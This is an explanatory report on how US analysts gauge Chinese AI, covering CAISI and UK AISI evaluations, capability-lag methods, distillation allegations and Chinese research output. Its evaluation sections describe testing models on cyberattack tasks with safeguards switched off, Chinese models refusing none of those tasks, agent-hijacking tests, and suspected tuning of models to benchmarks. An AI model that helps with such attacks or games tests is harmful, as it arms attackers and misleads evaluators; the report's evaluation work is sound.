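# US security concerns about Chinese AI research and the case for treating it as a strategic race

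## Background: what US analysts are trying to find out

Chinese work on artificial intelligence (AI) has been a national security concern for the US government since the late 2010s. US officials have to decide which computer chips American companies may sell to Chinese ones and whether American businesses can safely run Chinese AI models. They also have to estimate how long the United States has before a rival catches up. Chinese companies release many of their models for free and publish a good deal of research, which US analysts can examine closely, but unreleased models, military projects and the private intentions of China's leaders are much harder to observe.

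Judgements therefore differ, sometimes within the same month. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the spread of Chinese models in the American economy. The committees rejected the assumption that these models stay "safely six months behind" American ones, at least in cybersecurity and other critical areas of national security. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) gave nearly the opposite outlook in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writing that the gap might reach nine months because of US chip restrictions, a Chinese chip industry that is still maturing and a crackdown on copying from American models. Both could be right, because the committees were writing chiefly about hacking ability at the time, and Ahmed about where Chinese models in general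 may be heading. Much of the public disagreement similarly comes from people answering different questions.

### Three claims that often travel together

Warnings about Chinese AI usually contain one or more of three claims: that China is close to the United States or ahead of it, that China is hiding capability, and that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on many tasks. Each can be true without the others.

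Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trail the American ones by "several months or more". In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), he added that many Chinese companies publish their models with detailed technical reports, and that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices.

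Secret research is not necessarily advanced. The finest circuits on modern chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes but may not sell to China. Reuters revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had secretly built a prototype in an attempt to reproduce this existing technology. Chan judged that practical use was probably still years away.

A company can also pursue AGI while trailing its competitors and releasing its models openly. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers, both talk of reaching AGI, and both let anyone download their models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). A company's ambition also doesn't establish what the Chinese state wants.

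Distinguishing the claims matters for policy as well as logic. Someone who thinks China is close behind will want to protect a lead of months. Suspicion of a hidden programme is a reason to spend more on intelligence, whatever the public tests show. If both governments were racing for AGI, the pressing issue would be whether either could safely slow down, and how it would know that the other had slowed down too.

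### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Because newer models keep raising the standard, a Chinese model can equal last year's American frontier and still be behind. Analysts measure this gap as a capability lag, the time it takes a Chinese model to reach a level of ability after a US model has reached it. The lag varies by ability. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI (2026) matched its overall ability to that of an American model from December 2025 and its hacking ability to that of one from February 2026, so the lags were about six months and four months.

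Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed threshold. Ngor Luong, a staff analyst at a congressional commission on China, cites a demanding definition that the commission adopted in 2024, which requires systems to be at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) explains that the usual Chinese term puts the word "general" before "artificial". In Chinese documents, it refers to broadly capable AI and does not equate such systems with human intelligence. Translating the term as "AGI" can therefore make a plan to raise factory productivity look like a plan to build superhuman AI.

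Training an AI model sets the values of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Most Chinese models called "open" are open only in this sense, because their developers withhold the training data and sometimes the code. Most leading American models are closed, so customers use them through the developer's service and never hold the weights. Open weights give US analysts an unusual opportunity to run a rival's product on machines they control. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers with American chips and chose its own tests. This opportunity depends on decisions made in China, and according to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

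Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The American advantage is easiest to see in compute. Luong compares the largest known training runs of 2025 in each country. xAI's Grok 4, in the United States, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, some 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10^25. Luong also cites an estimate that four US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI facilities and equipment that year, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies.

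Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The important ones for AI cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. The US government also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods. It added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. Z.ai has kept releasing stronger models since then, which is one reason that access to American technology alone is a poor guide to what a Chinese laboratory can do.

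### Who makes the judgements in Washington

The intelligence agencies can draw on intercepted communications and human sources, but most of their conclusions stay secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates them, publishes an unclassified threat assessment each year. The edition of 18 March 2026 names China as "the most capable competitor" of the United States in AI. That phrase ranks China above other rivals but doesn't show how close it is to the United States. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), AI features far more prominently in this edition than in the previous two. The 2024 assessment focused on possible uses of AI, such as new weapons materials and surveillance, while the 2025 assessment described a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

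The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export controls. CAISI, part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models from both countries. Its published evaluations are the most detailed public evidence the government produces on Chinese models.

Congress also gathers its own information. For the joint report of November 2026, the two House committees spent seven months requesting documents and receiving briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. Members also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, where Luong works, has existed since October 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has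 a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models.

Think tanks supply much of the analysis that officials and legislators read, and these think tanks disagree with one another. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a 2026 paper "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants policymakers to measure how dangerous Chinese systems are in absolute terms instead of asking who leads. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises his argument.

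American AI companies know better than anyone what a frontier model can do, and they can see who is using their services. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) traces public allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to OpenAI and Anthropic. The House committees also relied on an unnamed American developer for the finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. These companies compete with the Chinese firms they describe, which doesn't prove their claims wrong but is a good reason to look for a second source.

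### How the concern developed

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. Go has great prestige in China, and commentators later compared the matches' effect on the country to the effect of the Soviet satellite Sputnik on the United States in 1957. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China the world leader in AI by 2030.

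Washington's response took several years to form. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission published its final report in March 2021. The commission's vice chair warned that the country lacked the strategy, organisation and resources to win the competition with China, according to the summary in LexLeader's *Who Has AI Advantage in US vs. China?*. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them to China, and it extended the rules a year later.

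In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came near the American frontier despite the controls and surprised much of Washington. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, followed on 16 July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the model caused awe and alarm. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published the first government tests of its hacking skills in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed it well below the best American models.

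On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* in Intelligence Community News, the agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to the unauthorised extraction of restricted capabilities. The accusation made a short capability lag harder to interpret, since a company that learns from a rival's model may follow closely without being able to overtake it.

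### The available evidence and its weak points

Analysts work from several kinds of material, and the main weakness of each is as follows.

- Tests of released models cover only what a company has chosen to release, and the release can come late: Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
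- China leads the world in the number of AI papers and patents, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, but such counts measure volume and miss whatever researchers keep to themselves.
- Official plans and leaders' speeches set out what the Chinese government wants its officials and foreign listeners to hear, which may differ from what it funds.
- Remarks by people inside Chinese laboratories come from closer to the work, yet the speakers have investors, recruits and regulators to think of.
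- Figures on chips and spending rest on estimates that can differ widely, such as the $98 billion that Bank of America gave for China's AI investment in 2025, more than twice the figure for the main cloud companies.
- Allegations of distillation depend heavily on account records that the American developers hold and outsiders can seldom inspect.
- Open-source intelligence, which is analysis of a foreign country from public material such as job notices and procurement records, yields fragments, and Chinese authorities can take the material offline.
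- Classified intelligence can reach work that China conceals, but the public usually sees the conclusion without the evidence and cannot judge how firmly one supports the other.

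## Tests of released Chinese models

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it on tasks and count how many it solves. These tests are the most direct evidence available for the claim that China is close to the United States or ahead of it.

The US government began publishing such tests in September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the centre first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, with British colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST renamed the centre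 CAISSI after these evaluations appeared.

### From test scores to months

Each benchmark yields the percentage of tasks a model solved, but percentages from hard and easy benchmarks cannot simply be averaged. CAISI instead combines them using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for examinations. The method uses many students' answers to many questions to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

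It uses the simplest version of the method. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

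A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It expressed the abilities in points, where a 200-point difference changes the odds by a factor of three.

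To convert score gaps into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes this step most fully. A model counts as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from its own country. CAISI fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting with the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning. The capability lag is the time from the date when the American line reached a Chinese model's score to that model's release. Analysts can also skip the line and look for an individual American model with about the same score.

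### DeepSeek V4 Pro as a worked example

In CAISI's May 2026 report, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times higher (3^2.3). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's odds would be 1 to 12.5, a success rate of about 7%.

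The same 460-point gap makes little difference on easy tasks. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.9% of the time, V4 still succeeds 98.8%. This is why two models can look nearly equal on an older, easier benchmark and far apart on a newer, harder one. On competition mathematics problems in the same report, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4 scored 97%.

V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI's statistical margin was 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month between GPT-5, at around 800 in August, and GPT-5.5, at 1260 in April 2026, so the margin changes the estimated gap by only roughly two weeks.

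Converting the gap in ability into months also makes the lag depend on the speed of American progress. If the US frontier had risen half as fast, the same gap would have been a lag of about sixteen months. If American progress speeds up, the gap in ability will widen even if the lag stays at eight months.

In DeepSeek's own technical report, which used benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months. By contrast, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 999, which means that V4 would solve only a quarter of the tasks that Opus 4.6 had an even chance of solving. CAISI checked that it was running V4 properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag therefore comes mainly from the choice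 of tasks.

### What the non-public benchmarks add

Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then succeed by recalling answers, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also tune a model to the style of a famous test without using its answers. Tests that outsiders have never seen rule out contamination and make this kind of tuning much harder.

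CAISI used two such tests on V4. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a working program in a different programming language, and hidden checks test whether the new version behaves like the old one. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning. CAISI used the test's "semi-private" set, which a few outside organisations may have seen. The table gives some of CAISI's results.

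| Benchmark | Open to the public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
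| FrontierScience (harder science problems) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |

The two software benchmarks make the best comparison. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both, yet V4 trailed it by 7 points on the public one and by 34 on the private one. Contamination or tuning would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness at unfamiliar work, and the scores can't show which is responsible. V4 also did poorly on the hacking puzzles even though they are public, which is evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation.

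A similar disagreement followed the release of GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

### Kimi K3: near the frontier at office work, well behind at hacking

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the strongest challenge yet to estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by six months or more. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* advertised frontier performance in coding, office work and reasoning, and outside results soon supported part of this. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, put K3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). In Arena's broader text ranking,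 K3 placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* took these rankings as evidence that the American lead might have collapsed. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Ryan Fedasiuk, whose paper declared that China had caught up, also argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag.

K3 also did well on a private benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which models must produce spreadsheets, presentations and design mock-ups from thousands of input files. The firm's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks it second with a rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. Because the tasks are private, K3 is unlikely to have done well by seeing them in training. The model was slow, averaging nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. On the firm's general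 index it scored level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out in April, which suggests a lag of about three months.

Moonshot conceded that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Import AI 465*, Clark quotes this admission and says he also suspects "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to well-known tests at the expense of wider ability. His suspicion was based on an impression rather than a measurement, and he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

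K3 did less well, however, in a government test of hacking. Within a week of its release, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI had tried it on two hacking evaluations. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

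The other evaluation was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and were open about its limits:

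- Because of the way K3 was hosted before its weights came out, they could run only a selection of tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.
- The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had planted a route to the goal. One success in ten shows that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks, which is a long way short of a hardened target.
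- They switched off the outer safeguards on the American models in order to measure what those models could do at most. Customers get versions with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so for someone looking for help with hacking the practical gap was narrower than the scores.

In CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. K3 therefore trailed both models at hacking, although it had equalled them on Artificial Analysis' general index. The comparison is approximate, because GLM-5.2's score changed from 21% to 24% between the two reports.

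The security firm Irregular got a consistent result with its own tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its benchmark of multi-stage attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular's report, says that closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026 and that K3 was the first open-weight model to do so. On the firm's hardest suite, which involves looking for flaws in real software, K3 made progress but had no verified success. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long tasks than to missing knowledge. Another explanation, from The Decoder, is that K3 may have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests.

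### Other estimates of the gap

Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into a single index and uses it to calculate the lag without fitting a trend line. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and counts the time since the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The longest lag came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

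Epoch's data run to December 2025, before Kimi K3, and the last entries show that a small difference in score can change the measured lag substantially. The highest Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April 2025, just outside the one-point tolerance, so the lag was still counted from o3's release and had reached eight and a half months by the end of the year. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, it would have counted as o3's equal and the lag would have dropped to about six months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max was 13 points wide. The long-run average is less sensitive to such errors than any single day's figure, because they partly cancel out.

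UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the leading open-weight models have been Chinese. In its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it used outside data to estimate that open-weight models were generally four to eight months behind. In July 2026 it published its own analysis of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. On the long simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

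Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found near-parity between US and Chinese models, with a gap of 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In March 2026 the American model Opus 4.6 had a leaderboard rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, was rated about 40 points lower. These are ratings of the kind Arena publishes, which use a scale from chess. A 40-point lead means that users would prefer Opus 4.6 in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The 2.7% figure is not meaningful in itself, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1.6% without changing any model.

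An article in the state-run China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gave a similar figure in October, around 3%, and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's figure had been lower in March, and lower still in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed o1 by 0.4%. The claimed record is therefore either based on a different measure or wrong.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of tasks. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, almost level with GPT-5's 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. An analyst who gives more weight to knowledge questions will report a close race, while one who gives more weight to long, practical tasks will report a clear American lead. Neither is wrong, but the long tasks bear more directly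 on US security concerns.

Arena users can see at once whether a web page looks good and responds to clicks, but they rarely notice insecure code. Every leading model can also handle many of their requests, so style decides those votes. But these limits alone don't justify dismissing K3's Arena results. On Artificial Analysis' office tasks, K3 was strong on correctness and analysis and comparatively weak on presentation, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that merely pleased its users.

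Testers also have to decide how much work a model may do on each task. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and a cap on tokens penalises a model that reasons at length. Some users of K3 objected that the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt probably stopped it before it had done its best on the simulated network. UK AISI checked for this problem on its short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same American models as before. It published no such check for K3 on the network attack, so the objection to that result has not been answered.

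The same token allowance also costs much more with some models than with others. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could run V4 Pro about 70 times for each run of Opus 4.5, and might care more about the chance that at least one of those runs succeeds than about the average number of steps completed.

Finally, a model's score depends on how skilfully the tester prompts and equips it, which evaluators call elicitation. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise them. Weak elicitation of Chinese models makes them look further behind than they are, but only a very large effect could explain a gap like that between 32%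 and 76%.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a political interest in how Chinese models perform. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", as NIST reported. A sceptic could fairly ask whether CAISI would publish a finding that a Chinese model was ahead.

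Several findings in CAISI's later reports don't fit Lutnick's line. In September 2025 it found that an American model could do the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the publicly available attacks for hijacking AI agents worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. The best reassurance about its findings comes from UK AISI, which used different tasks and matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability on short tasks to Opus 4.6, the same American model that CAISI had picked.

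One technical objection is that the formula gives each model a single ability score, which assumes that a model better at one task is better at every other task, apart from luck. Kimi K3 is a clear counterexample, since it equals GPT-5.5 at general work but trails it at hacking. CAISI defends the single score as simple and good at predicting results, and it fits a separate version of the formula to the hacking benchmarks. That is a reasonable answer for hacking, but the overall lag is still an average over abilities that may be improving at different rates.

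The weight given to each skill also affects the overall result. In the May report, CAISI gave abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight, although it listed a result for only one test of it, ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 did badly. The July report on GLM-5.2 listed no abstract reasoning test and added ExploitBench. The overall lag fell from about eight months to about six between the two reports. Some of that fall may be due to the change of tests and some to better Chinese models, but CAISI's published figures don't show how much is due to each.

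One problem with private tests is that outsiders cannot examine the questions. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench but would lose the benefit of secrecy if it published the tasks. Sharing the tasks with a trusted foreign institute would partly solve the problem.

### The latest figures, October to December 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. It ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' general index with 55 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The older K3 scored 44 on the October index, down from 57 in July. Artificial Analysis had presumably made the index harder, since the model had not become worse, so only scores from the same edition are comparable.

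K3.1 Pro's strengths were very uneven. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 67%, compared with K3's 13%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 52%, only slightly above K3's 47% and below the 61% of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on extended coding projects but scores only 38% on scientific computing, against 68% for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen warns that Moonshot assembled these comparisons from tests run under differing conditions. Any estimate of how far K3.1 Pro lags would depend on the task, since it would be ahead on some of these and many months behind on others.

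In November the House Homeland Security Committee listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies adopt Chinese models. Ahmed's figure of nine months, given that same month, was a forecast, so it doesn't contradict a measurement of what K3.1 Pro could already do.

For the most recent test, dated 8 December, UK AISI built new simulated networks with stronger defences, including real-time antivirus software, which addressed one of the main criticisms of its July test. K3.1 Pro performed about as well on them as Anthropic's June 2026 model, Mythos 5, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too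 few to rank the models on a difference of one. Neither model completed the hardest network.

K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November. UK AISI concluded that the gap of four to seven months had "broadly held" since July. Over that time, the models anyone could download had become much more capable. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so it can watch for dangerous requests and block them. K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

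## What published Chinese research shows

Research papers usually appear before there is a model to test, name the people who did the work and their employers, and cover subjects that have not yet led to a product. Some analysts count papers by searching a database for certain terms and assigning each paper to a country by its authors' employers. They then compare the countries' totals or how often later papers cite the work. Others collect the papers on one subject and read them to work out who is doing what and who is funding it. Counting covers a whole field quickly, while reading takes months, requires Chinese and depends on the analyst's judgement of which papers matter.

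### Why paper counts put China ahead

By October 2016, when the White House released NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, US officials had a count that showed China ahead in research on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI models. (NITRD coordinates federal research on computing.) The count covered journal articles that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network", according to Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research*. China had published more of these articles than the United States since mid-2013 and also led in articles that other researchers had cited, according to the World Economic Forum's *The US used to be the world leader in this key area* (2016).

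The Chinese total for 2015 was only around 350 articles, and researchers in the field present much of their best work at conferences. The count showed that Chinese researchers had taken up the new method early, but it was a poor guide to who would build the strongest systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol seven months before the plan came out.

Ten years later, the Chinese lead in papers is much better documented. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey that also produced the 2.7% figure for the gap between models, ranks China first in the world in AI publications, citations and patents. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* puts China's share of publications at 17.8%. The table compares China and the US on three other measures from the index.

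| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 41 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

China is well ahead on citations, the two countries tie on the most-cited papers, and the United States is well ahead on models. The tie is the least certain of these results because it comes from a secondary summary, BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*. Stanford's own highlights give only the Chinese figure, which was 33 in 2021.

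The rankings differ largely because universities write most of the papers and companies build most of the models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from a university. A large university system therefore raises a country's paper count but doesn't necessarily give it more frontier models. Citation counts are also skewed toward China, because researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country and China has many researchers.

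The model count is also an imperfect measure of the frontier. Epoch AI picks "notable" models by hand and may include one because it is historically significant or often cited. It also keeps adding models to its list, which probably explains why Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the same chapter, has different counts of 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones. The ratio is about 1.7 to 1 in both versions.

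Patents show the same split between volume and influence. CIW reports that China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents.

### A watchboard for Chinese AI

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and the China specialist Huey-Meei Chang have led a series of studies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on who in China is working towards general AI, and by what route. The studies rely more on reading publications than on counting them.

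Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, described the work of some 30 organisations, which they chose for their standing, their published research and their declared aims on Chinese websites. They sorted the work into three routes:

- **Machine learning**, which includes the large language models behind today's chatbots.
- **Brain-inspired AI**, which copies features of the brain and at its most ambitious would map a whole brain and reproduce it in a computer.
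- **Brain-computer interfaces**, which connect a person's brain to a machine so that the two together can do more than either alone.

The team also built a pilot early-warning system, called a "watchboard", around a database of Chinese scientists and institutes. Analysts list signs of progress, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, hiring from abroad and the "disappearance" of known researchers or lines of research. They turn these into 100 to 200 search terms in Chinese and English. Software periodically searches the database, collections of scholarly papers and the news for these terms, and people check what it flags.

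Xiamen University had dropped out of a well-known survey of AGI projects after its "China-Brain Project" ended in 2011. The study's searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there, continuing papers on AGI, and 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent. The study acknowledged that it had not found a "hot" AGI programme but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". That is a worrying standard for a warning system, because it lets a weak result count as confirmation.

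Hannas and colleagues had overlooked Wuhan, an inland city. Its university's School of Information Management published more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other institution in 2015, and it came second in 2020 with 1,249. China's national science foundation had also given one Wuhan scientist $10.2 million for brain mapping, nearly 90 times its average grant for projects on AI and the brain, but Hannas and colleagues set this grant aside as an outlier. These signs made sense to them only after May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the technology company Huawei announced plans for a general AI platform in the city. Hannas and colleagues reported this miss candidly, and it makes a better case for steady monitoring than the Xiamen example does.

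They did not try to measure China's progress or compare it with other countries', and they warned that they might have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory. They asked for a team of about eleven people, most of them Chinese linguists, to run the watchboard properly.

### What 850 papers on "cognitive AI" could show

CSET followed with *China's Cognitive AI Research* in 2023, which tested whether Chinese scientists who said they were working towards general AI were publishing research to match. The team began with a dozen subjects that might help AI overcome its limits, including memory, reasoning, planning and self-awareness. It searched Chinese and international databases for papers on these subjects from 2018 to 2022. Each paper received two points for an expert's approval and one each for a good journal, a national funder, frequent citations and frequent downloads.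 The team used papers with three or more points to find other work by the same authors. After further searches and several rounds of pruning, 850 papers remained.

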